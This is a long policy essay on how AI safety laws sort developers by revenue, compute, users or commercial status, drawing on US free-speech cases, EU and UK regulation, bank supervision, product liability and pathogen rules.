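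The compute threshold in American AI laws fits this reasoning well. A government can argue that models trained with more than 10^26 operations may have abilities that others lack, even though compute is an imperfect guide. A revenue test is harder to defend on these grounds. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not restricted other violent entertainment. The Court saw such gaps as a sign that a government may be targeting a speaker it dislikes rather than the harm it describes. If the large company challenged SB 53, its lawyers could ask why the funded lab may release an equally capable model without a safety framework.

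California could answer that it exempted the lab from some duties to avoid burdening young companies, and courts do not usually require a legislature to solve a whole problem at once. Whether the state would win might depend on how closely the judges examined the law, which depends on whether they consider it a restriction on speech.

The worry about abuse applies to AI even if the state would win. The FRONTIER Act's top tier contains about five companies, whose chatbots answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. An official who could choose which of those companies had the heaviest duties would have some power over what they say. Officials can only raise the bill's thresholds, so they could not use that power to add a company that had displeased the government. But they could remove a favoured company that had spent $15 billion from the top tier by raising its spending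 threshold from $10 billion to $20 billion. The bill's criteria are meant to prevent this, and a court would have to enforce them.

### Are model weights speech?

The argument for treating model weights as speech starts with Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1990s. The US government classed encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish the program's source code (its human-readable text) online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The panel reasoned that cryptographers used source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules let officials block publication without clear limits or prompt court review.

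*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Other appeals courts agreed that code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another agreed but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It applied a more lenient test because it found that the government was regulating what the program did rather than what it expressed.

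Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody writes them and nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. They more closely resemble object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether its reasoning covered object code. But researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can examine them, and the university group releases its model for much the same reason as it publishes a paper. Someone who downloads the weights can test the group's claims in ways that a written description would not allow.

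If courts followed *Corley*, the government could restrict the release of weights because of what a computer can do with them, as long as it had an important reason and did not restrict much more than it needed to. A rule that covered only models found in testing to have a dangerous ability would be easier to defend than one that covered every model. Requiring government approval before release, as Schiff's MONITOR Act would, is legally riskier because courts are especially hostile to such prior restraints.

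None of these arguments depends on who publishes the weights. If publishing them is speech, an individual has the same right to do it as a large company. If it isn't, lawmakers need only a reasonable basis for their size thresholds, and compliance costs would probably provide one.

### Safety reports and compelled speech

Most American AI laws don't forbid the release of weights. They require developers to publish information, and a law that makes a company speak can also violate the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the three tests that courts use:

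- Strict scrutiny, the usual test when a law tells someone what to say, requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Few laws survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech, requires a substantial reason and a law that is no broader than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, lets a government require purely factual and uncontroversial statements in commerce. Most laws survive it.

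The first major AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, while Anthropic and OpenAI are complying with it, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit*. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models.

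Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test and thought it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary. He warned that xAI might still win as the case develops, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note. xAI appealed, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company at a hearing on 18 November.

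Nine days earlier the Ninth Circuit had ruled on two California climate laws with revenue thresholds. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report how climate change might affect their business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated the required statements differently:

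| Required statement | Test | Preliminary result |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | The duty stays in force |
| Emissions of its suppliers and customers | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

The judges accepted facts about a company's own operations but objected to statements about other people's conduct and to predictions on a politically contested subject. In Morrison Foerster's account, the revenue thresholds played no part in this reasoning. The court had taken a similar approach in 2024, when it blocked a California law that made social-media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. That law had a revenue threshold of $100 million, but the court based its decision on the requirement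 that companies describe their policies in the state's politically charged categories.

For SB 53, this suggests that the reports required of every frontier developer are fairly safe from legal challenge, because a model's release date, languages and intended uses are facts about a product. The large developers' duties are more open to challenge. A safety framework partly describes what the company already does, which a court might treat as fact, but it must also assess catastrophic risks that haven't happened and that experts dispute. That assessment resembles a climate-risk report. California could reply that SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions, and that customers learn more about a product from its safety tests than from a forecast of future climate laws.

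If the state lost that argument, much of the difference between SB 53's two tiers would disappear. The funded lab and the large company would still have to report releases and incidents, but neither would have to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk.

The ruling on suppliers and customers also matters for open-weight models. If a law required the original developer to report what strangers had done with its weights, the developer would have to collect facts from people it doesn't control or publish guesses, like a company estimating its suppliers' emissions. A duty to report on its own tests before release would be much easier to defend.

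Commercial speech doctrine favours small releasers in one respect. AB 2013 has no size threshold, and Bernal upheld it for now because xAI offers a product in a market. The individual who uploads a model for free and doesn't plan to sell anything could argue that there is no actual or potential transaction. If that argument succeeded, a public disclosure duty would face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit. The university group could make a similar argument, but the funded lab would find it harder because its backers presumably expect a product eventually. The same disclosure law might therefore be constitutional when applied to a company but not to a hobbyist. This gives lawmakers a legal reason to distinguish releasers by commercial status, though that status doesn't indicate how dangerous their models are.

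Lawmakers can reduce these problems by requiring action instead of publication. The Ninth Circuit faulted SB 261 partly because California could have regulated emissions directly. By the same logic, a state worried about dangerous models could require developers to test them and protect the weights from theft. Courts would ordinarily treat such duties as rules about conduct. First Amendment doctrine may therefore lead cautious legislators to choose heavier safety laws over light transparency laws, even though it is supposed to protect companies from the government.

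xAI has argued that even some safety duties affect speech. In April 2026 it sued over a Colorado law that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. According to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company said that compliance would force it to retrain its chatbot Grok to express the state's views on fairness. That argument is plausible for rules about fairness. It is much less convincing for a rule against helping someone to make a pathogen, because the state's objection is to the help and not to an opinion.

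### Privileges and burdens

Press law gives AI lawmakers good reason to be wary of exemptions based on status. White worried that criminals would set up sham newspapers, and a company could set up a non-profit to release its models if non-profits had no duties. An exemption for academic research would give companies a reason to publish through a friendly university. Courts could investigate these arrangements, but they would have to decide what counts as real research, a kind of question that the California judges declined to answer about journalism. Case-by-case definitions also work less well for open-weight models, because a court may need years to decide whether a releaser qualified and the weights will have spread within hours.

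The comparison with press law is weaker on equal treatment. In *Branzburg*, the Court cited the lonely pamphleteer as a reason not to give big publishers special rights, and it treated everyone equally by giving the privilege to nobody. With AI duties, equal treatment would mean either freeing the large company or placing its duties on the individual. Nobody in the press cases proposed making a pamphleteer bear a metropolitan newspaper's legal costs. The individual couldn't pay the large company's compliance costs, so a rule that imposed the same duties on both would in practice allow only the large company to publish.

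Libel law is the part of press law that imposes the same duties on bloggers and newspapers, and it can do so because it requires little in advance. Cox had to avoid making false accusations carelessly, which takes a careful blogger almost no effort, but she did not have to register, write a plan or hire an auditor before she posted. A similar rule for AI might forbid anyone to release a model if they know, or recklessly ignore, that it would give strangers serious help with an attack.

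But libel law mostly acts after publication, on the assumption that a court can repair much of the damage with money and a public finding that the accusation was false. A model can do harm that no court can repair, and the individual could not pay $2.5 million, let alone the cost of a catastrophe. Newspapers can also print a correction for the readers who saw the mistake, while someone who releases an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy.

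## What do other regulated fields show about size and status?

Courts are wary of laws that sort publishers by size or status, but lawmakers in other fields routinely use such criteria. Banking rules vary with a bank's assets, and online-safety laws with a service's number of users. Product-liability law depends on whether the seller is in business, and European software law has a special class for non-profit foundations. American law on dangerous pathogens, by contrast, depends only on what a laboratory holds. Before adopting any of these criteria for AI, lawmakers need to check that the reason for it still applies there.

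### The bank that tripled in two years

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose collapse could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets. The rules covered capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly) and stress tests. Size is a reasonable trigger here because a bank's assets are mostly loans made with other people's deposits, so a larger bank can usually do more damage when it fails.

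The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* records that some observers thought the post-crisis bank rules were an overcorrection. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic coverage to $250 billion in assets. This freed banks with $50 billion to $100 billion, of which the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* counted five. The Federal Reserve could still apply the rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, and chose to apply a lighter version.

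Silicon Valley Bank had $71 billion in assets in 2019 and $211 billion two years later. Its customers were mostly technology companies with deposits far above the insured limit, and it had invested their money in long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's regulator closed it that morning.

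The Federal Reserve's review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank found that raising the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion had delayed that supervision by at least three years. The bank passed $100 billion in June 2021, but the stricter standards first applied in July 2022, and its first official stress test would have come in 2024. Supervisors held back because they did not want to seem to apply large-bank standards to smaller banks. The bank's good rating from when it was smaller also made its new supervisory team slower to downgrade it.

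It is harder to say whether the old rules would have saved the bank. The review calculated that in December 2022 the bank would have held about 9 percent less in easily sold assets than the old rules required, and so would have had to act. But the Federal Reserve concedes that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. The bank might also have limited its size and foreign business to avoid the rules. The Federal Reserve's inspector general put more of the blame on supervisors. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general blamed the 2018 changes for weaker supervision only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

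The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports another view, that the bank's problems were ordinary and better addressed by rules that apply to all banks. It also notes that the government guaranteed the uninsured deposits because it feared panic would spread to other banks. The bank therefore mattered to the whole system even though it was below the $250 billion line.

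The most useful lesson for AI is that a firm that grows quickly can become dangerous while its regulators still treat it as small, and long transition periods make this worse. The FRONTIER Act's monthly calculation and 90-day minimum for compliance are better than the bank rules on this point. But its revenue test has a flaw that the bank rules didn't have. When a bank's deposits triple, its assets grow too, whereas the funded lab can train a far more capable model without earning any revenue.

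### Wikipedia and the suicide forum

The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. PPC Land, a trade publication, explains that the drafters based the threshold on users instead of revenue because the harms they had in mind grow with the number of people a service reaches.

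The user count applies regardless of status. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated in November 2026, includes Wikipedia, which a non-profit runs, alongside Amazon and several pornography sites. In August, the Commission added ChatGPT, which had 159.1 million users, as a search engine. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission has used its powers to fine X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

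A service can also lose its designation if its audience shrinks. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025 because the pornography site's audience had fallen below 45 million, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. Ending the duties makes sense if they are about reach, but the smaller audience was not evidence that the site had become safer for its remaining users.

A user threshold, unlike a revenue threshold, would cover the funded lab if it offered a popular free chatbot. But like South Korea's user count, it could leave people who run open weights on their own computers out of its count.

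Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar upper tier, and Parliament argued for years about whom it should include. According to Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, a service is in Category 1, which has the most extra duties, if it has more than 34 million monthly British users and an algorithm that recommends content. If users can also forward or share each other's posts, 7 million is enough. (Ofcom is the regulator.)

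*Categorisation of services in the Online Safety Act* recounts that Baroness Morgan, a former Conservative minister, led a campaign in the House of Lords to categorise services by risk as well as size. She and her allies were concerned about small sites that promote suicide, extremism or eating disorders. Suicide-prevention charities were among those who had pressed the government to include such sites, according to *Categorisation of services*, but it left them out. Ofcom's chief executive wrote to the government that the smallest services "can represent a significant risk to UK citizens" (Dawes, 2024).

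The government's defence was partly practical. In a letter to another member of the Lords, the minister for online safety accepted that the act allowed a threshold without a user count (Jones, 2025). But ministers had to write the test into regulations themselves and could not let Ofcom or coroners pick out dangerous sites one by one. A test based only on a site's features risked catching "hundreds of small, low risk services", because a harmless hobby forum may have the same features as a dangerous one. AI lawmakers would face the same problem if they defined dangerous models by general features. The EU's AI Act partly avoids it by letting the European Commission designate a particular model.

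Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) state that every service covered by the British act, whatever its size, must act against illegal content. One test of this rule was a suicide forum that had been cited in connection with more than 130 British deaths, according to Antoniou's *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (2026). Ofcom opened an investigation in April 2025, less than a month after the duties took effect (*Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum*, 2025). In July the forum blocked visitors with British internet addresses, but in November the charity Samaritans found that those visitors could still reach it through a copy at another address. Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 in May 2026 and began preparing to ask a court to have the site blocked or cut off from other companies' services.

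The site stayed open to anyone for thirteen months, which is a long time for a site like that, but putting it in Category 1 would probably not have helped much. Many of the extra duties cover things like identity checks, terms of service and the treatment of journalism, and a provider that had ignored the basic duties was unlikely to obey more elaborate ones. Small, dangerous sites need a regulator that looks for them and acts quickly. The government promised something of the kind, and in Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, a minister praises Ofcom's special taskforce on "small but risky services".

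The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, made the opposite complaint, that the act selects services by their users and features rather than their risk to the public. In August 2025, a legal challenge involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, failed to overturn the thresholds. In July 2026, Ofcom decided that Wikipedia was not currently in Category 1 and put it on a list of services that are close to the threshold but have no additional duties.

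Ofcom's list of services that may soon reach the threshold would be worth copying. It includes services with at least 75 percent of the required users and some of the relevant features. Bank supervisors could have used a similar list in 2020.

### In the business of selling

Under strict liability, a seller must pay for the harm that a defective product causes even if the seller was as careful as possible. American courts mostly took the rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The *Restatement* limits the rule to people "engaged in the business of selling such a product". This includes a cinema that sells popcorn, even though popcorn is not its main business, but not someone who sells a car or a jar of jam to a neighbour.

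Yohn (1993), in *Jones v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transp. Auth*, applied this exception to an electrical contractor that had leased out a truck with a lifting bucket. A man was severely injured when the truck touched live wires. The judge dismissed the strict-liability claim because the contractor had leased out fewer than ten pieces of equipment in over ten years. He quoted the *Restatement*'s reason for the rule, that a business supplying the public takes on a special responsibility for safety and its customers have to rely on it.

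The exception for casual sellers is not defined by size, but a company's size can help it qualify. In *Sukljian v Charles Ross and Son Co*, New York's highest court treated General Electric as a casual seller of a used industrial mill. Judge Alexander dissented because the company held frequent, well-advertised sales of up to 300 lots of surplus equipment. By his account, the majority relied on the fact that General Electric was a "huge corporation", which made these sales a small part of its activities. On his reading, its size helped it escape a duty that a small dealer in used machinery would have had.

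The majority thought that a casual seller owed the buyer, at most, a warning about defects that the seller knew of and the buyer could not easily see. The individual in the AI example could meet a duty like that with almost no effort. But the warning would do little good if the people most interested in the model downloaded it because it lacked safeguards.

The business test fits accidents fairly well, because a company that sells access to a model chooses how to train it, can test it first and can spread the cost of claims across its customers. It fits misuse less well, since the victim of a cyberattack never relied on the developer of the attacker's model. The later *Restatement (Third)*, quoted by Open Casebook, covers people in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" products. That wording might cover a company that gave away weights to attract customers, but it would not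 cover a hobbyist.

European law will soon apply the business test explicitly to software. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Its recitals name AI system providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer can be a single person, and the directive has no exemption for small firms.

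The directive does exclude free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". The European Union explains in the recitals that such software helps research and innovation, and that its makers have not put it on the market. Free supply can still be commercial, for example when users pay with their personal data. Non-profits are outside the directive in principle, unless they supply software commercially.

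The university group is therefore probably not liable. Even if published weights don't count as open-source software, a non-commercial release should be exempt, because the directive makes manufacturers liable only for what they supply commercially. The weights might not count because the recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, and many developers release only the weights. If a medical company builds the group's model into a product and the model injures a patient, the patient can claim from the company but not from the university. This puts the liability on the business that chose to use the model and could have tested it.

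Size appears in one minor clause. If a manufacturer uses a component from a small software firm, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't reclaim its losses from that firm. The injured person can still sue either of them, so the clause gives small firms some protection from their larger customers without making the public bear the loss.

The directive also has a better test for modified products than the AI Act's guidelines. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. The test does not depend on how much computing the modification used, so a start-up that spent $300 removing a model's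 safeguards and then sold the modified model could be liable for it.

However, if the original developer had foreseen that people would remove the safeguards, as the AI Act's guidelines imply it should, the start-up could argue that its change was not substantial. The victim might then pursue the original developer, arguing that safeguards anyone could remove for $300 were defective from the start. The developer would answer that the defect arose later. No court has yet decided such a case.

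The directive does not cover an individual who uploads the same altered model for free, with no commercial purpose, and that individual could not pay much compensation anyway. It also does not cover the losses of any company whose network an attacker damages with the model, because only human beings can claim.

### Europe's software stewards

Much of the world's commercial software depends on free components that a few volunteers maintain. An attacker spent about two years winning the trust of the main volunteer behind xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, and in 2024 hid a back door in it. A Microsoft engineer noticed it before most systems had installed the new version. The project had almost no resources, yet a flaw in it could have exposed a huge number of computers.

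The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for software and connected devices. Manufacturers must design products securely, fix flaws and report those that attackers are exploiting, and they risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. When the European Commission proposed the law, open-source foundations feared it would treat them as manufacturers of software they gave away. Legislators responded by creating a class called the open-source software steward.

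A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, but isn't its manufacturer. Foundations that coordinate volunteers are one example. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain flaws and incidents. Regulators can order it to correct its failings but can't fine it. A hobbyist who publishes code outside any commercial activity has no duties. A manufacturer that uses free components must check them with due diligence.

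The steward class depends on status, but it also reflects the fact that a foundation can have more influence over security than an individual contributor. It is too early to judge the results, since the reporting duties began in September 2026 and most of the act applies only from December 2027. The xz case also shows a gap in the class, because only a legal person can be a steward and a lone volunteer therefore can't be one, however many companies use the software.

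A similar class would suit the university group if the group kept supporting its model and companies built products on it. The group could write a short policy, name someone to receive reports of dangerous behaviour and tell the authorities about serious ones without hiring a lawyer. But much of a software steward's value comes from organising repairs. Most companies install a security update when they hear about a flaw, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it will keep the old version. The duty on manufacturers to check components would not stop that person either, because a criminal who runs a model at home is not making a product for sale.

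### Whoever holds the pathogen

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist from Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. Congress responded in 1996 by controlling transfers of dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession.

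The resulting rules cover "select agents", a list of several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. A laboratory that holds one must register with the government, whether it belongs to a large university, a drug company or a two-person start-up. It must also write security and safety plans, train its staff, keep records and accept inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, require further security, whoever holds them.

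The rules make one exception for quantity. A researcher may hold small amounts of a listed toxin, such as ricin, without registering, because a toxin does not multiply and a small amount can poison only a limited number of people. The exception does not cover living bacteria and viruses, because a few of them can multiply into billions. Open weights are more like the bacteria, because one copy can be used to make any number of others.

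The record gives little reason to assume that large, well-funded institutions are safe. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's laboratory for infectious diseases. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead. A rule that exempted small laboratories would have covered both cases, unlike one that exempted large or official laboratories.

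The registration list covers only known agents, so officials have to update it as researchers create or discover others. Compliance also costs a small laboratory proportionally more than a large one, but the small one can avoid the requirements entirely by working on something less dangerous. That option makes the lack of a size exemption much easier to defend.

The underlying reason applies to AI better than the method does. If a single model could help a stranger cause mass deaths, a small budget would be an odd reason to excuse the person who released it. But biologists can usually identify a listed bacterium with a standard test, while researchers still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A pathogen also stays in a freezer unless somebody takes it out, whereas open weights soon have too many holders for a government to register.

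### The borrowed triggers and the four releasers

The table shows which releasers each trigger would cover if an AI law copied it. It assumes that tests found a seriously dangerous ability in the models of the large company, the funded lab and the individual, but not in the university group's.

| Borrowed trigger | Large company | Funded lab | University group | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
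| Very many users, as for platforms | Yes, if its service is popular | Only if it runs a popular service | No | No |
| Commercial supply, as for products | Yes | Yes, once it supplies the model commercially | Probably not | No |
| Sustained support for free software, as for stewards | Full duties instead, as a manufacturer | Full duties instead, if it is commercial | Light duties | No |
| Holding a listed hazard, as for pathogens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

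Size is a good basis for legal duties where each additional customer, deposit or gram adds to the possible harm. Commercial status is useful where being in business gives the seller control over the product and the money to remedy harm. Neither helps much when a single small holder can cause a disaster. Of the rules in the table, only the pathogen rules were written for that case, and only they cover individuals.

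The fields that use size also differ from American AI law in what they require of those below the size threshold. A small bank still needs a charter and regular examinations, and the suicide forum still had to deal with illegal content. Size determines how much more the largest firms must do. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also have a lower tier, but it almost certainly leaves the individual with no duties.

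## How can a law reach dangerous releases by those it exempts?

Lawmakers can reserve expensive duties, such as audits, for big developers and still reach small releasers. They can ban particular acts, put duties on the sites that host models, let victims sue, or change what triggers the duties and who may adjust those triggers. A ban is the most direct of these methods, and Europe began applying one to suppliers of any size on 2 December 2026.

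### Europe's ban on nudification tools

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites research that found 181 websites offering them, with an average of more than 40 million visitors a month last winter. The EU now bans these tools and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has no threshold for revenue, spending or compute, and the maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

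The European Union forbids anyone to supply a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also forbids the supply of a general image generator with inadequate safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it "without requiring significant technical modification". The second rule matters most for large companies. According to 444, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into X, made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

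Small developers can meet the safeguards rule without a compliance department. The recitals suggest removing such material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests for it, and filtering the model's output. They also say a developer's duties after someone bypasses the safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, and they mention open-source releases. If the university group published an image generator, it would need to take sensible precautions beforehand, but nobody could expect it to monitor other people's computers.

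The ban applies less clearly to someone who shares only weights. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, points out that it covers AI systems, and a file of weights may not be a system until somebody adds software to run it. He thinks that a person who fine-tunes an open model to undress people would count as a provider, and that the AI Act's open-source exemption would not help them. The ban may apply even if the person doesn't charge for the tool, because it covers "putting into service" as well as placing on the market, and the act's definition of putting into service doesn't mention commercial activity.

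How much the original developer has to prevent will also depend on how the phrase about technical modification is interpreted. If fine-tuning on 20 photographs counts as a significant modification, the developer of an open image model does not have to prevent what add-ons make possible. If it doesn't count, the developer needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and such safeguards may not exist. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so it can still settle the point.

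Private use is another gap. Alexandersson writes that the ban applies to private individuals who use these tools, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act still exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses such a tool at home to undress a colleague in a photograph is therefore probably outside the ban, though national criminal law may apply.

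Enforcement of the EU's deepfake ban has started badly. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, according to a German think tank's research, which was reported by Politico and cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires. The law professor Philipp Hacker, quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the rules will at least make large companies think harder about safeguards. That would be useful, but large companies were already the easiest for the law to reach.

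### Britain's offence, and the limits of judging by purpose

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, made it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence applies whether the offender is a company or a teenager, and whether or not anyone paid. It avoids the argument about weights by defining a tool to include any information in electronic form, which plainly covers a file of weights.

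The tool must have been "made or adapted" for creating such images, so the offence does not cover a general image generator that is merely able to create them. Such a strict law also makes testing difficult, because a developer may commit a crime if its model produces these images during a test. In November 2025 the government proposed allowing authorised testers to check models for this.

Judging a tool by its purpose works well here because almost nobody has a good reason to offer one that undresses strangers in photos or depicts child abuse. It works much less well for hacking, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wants to fix it. The individual who removed a model's refusals could truthfully say that security researchers had asked for it. A ban on models "intended" for cyberattacks would catch only people who advertised them for that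 purpose.

Lawmakers could require proof of recklessness instead of purpose, as in the rule modelled on libel law. The prosecution would have to prove that the releaser knew of a serious danger and ignored it, which is hard if the releaser never tested the model. To address this, a government laboratory could test public models and notify everyone distributing a model if it gave real help with, say, a biological attack. Anybody who kept sharing it could then no longer plead ignorance. But the notice would come after the release, when people already had copies.

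### Sites that host models

Thousands of people upload altered models, but most of them use a few sites, so a duty on the sites can reach releasers whom no threshold covers. California's AB 853 will do this in a small way from January 2027, by barring sites from knowingly offering for download any generative AI system that does not put hidden marks in its output showing which system made it.

A developer has a duty to add these marks only if its system has more than a million monthly users, but the hosting rule has no minimum. Someone whose image model has 200 users therefore has no direct duty to add them, yet the site apparently can't knowingly host the model without the marks. The university group would also be a host under the law's wording if it offered an image generator on its own web page.

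AB 853 deals with where images come from and does nothing about dangerous abilities. Anyone who downloads an open image generator can also usually delete the code that adds the marks the law relies on. The law is still a useful example because it reaches small developers by regulating the sites that host their models, which have staff and lawyers and can remove models.

The two best-known hosts already have their own rules. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Many of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues studied also broke the hosts' terms.

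Hugging Face also lets people run models on its own site, on pages called Spaces. The non-profit AI Forensics gave nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces a plain six-word request to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did so. In a wider audit, only 3 percent of Spaces showed any sign of checking their output, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*. The lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, said in IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* that the site itself applied no safeguards and left them to each developer.

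AI Forensics then set up non-working Spaces and recorded what visitors asked for over seven days. Of more than 1,000 requests, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those (about three in five of all requests) sought to undress or sexualise someone. People with innocent requests have many other tools, so the sample may overstate how common such requests are among the site's users, but it still shows that demand was easy to find. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the police and the French media regulator.

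Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports the argument that Europe's ban won't address the problem because the tools that undress people aren't apps. That seems only partly right. A working image editor on a web page is an AI system in any ordinary sense, so the ban probably covers whoever supplies it. The argument is stronger for files of model weights.

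A host can screen every request to a model running on a Space. Hugging Face's *ncii-light-guard-v01* is a small model made for this purpose, but a developer has to choose to install it. When a model is offered as a download, the host can only inspect the file and its description, then keep or remove it.

A host that screened every model on its site would make many mistakes. Suppose the site has two million models, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the screening detects 95 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would find 950 dangerous models and flag about 20,000 harmless ones, or 21 for every correct detection. If the law punished the host for each dangerous model it missed, the host would be tempted to delete everything flagged, including a lot of academic work. A duty to act quickly on specific complaints would cause less damage, but it would only apply after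 someone had noticed a dangerous model and reported it.

Removing models from one site also pushes them to others. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from the companies that processed its payments. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, where users had reposted them. Giving all large hosts the same duties would stop models from moving between them, but not to foreign sites or file-sharing networks. Those are harder to find and use, which will put off some people who want to make fake nude images of a classmate, but few who are planning a serious attack.

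### Who pays for the damage?

Negligence law already applies to every releaser, whatever its size. A victim has to show that the releaser owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused their loss. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for carelessness that courts still use. A person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

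Suppose the individual's altered model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $1 billion loss. The expected loss, P × L, is then $1 million. Leaving the safeguards in place would have cost the individual nothing, so by this formula the individual was plainly careless.

But the threat of a lawsuit would barely affect the individual's decision. For somebody with $20,000 in savings, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it all is an expected loss of only $20. The large company, which could pay the whole $1 billion, would have reason to spend up to $1 million on prevention. The funded lab starts out in much the same position as the company, but once it has only $100 million left, its expected loss falls to $100,000, even though its model is no safer. A university would normally be liable for its research group's carelessness, though some American states limit claims against public universities.

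Compulsory insurance would partly solve this for the lab, because the insurer would still have money after the lab ran out. It would be much harder to impose on people who upload files under false names. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, treat insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it.

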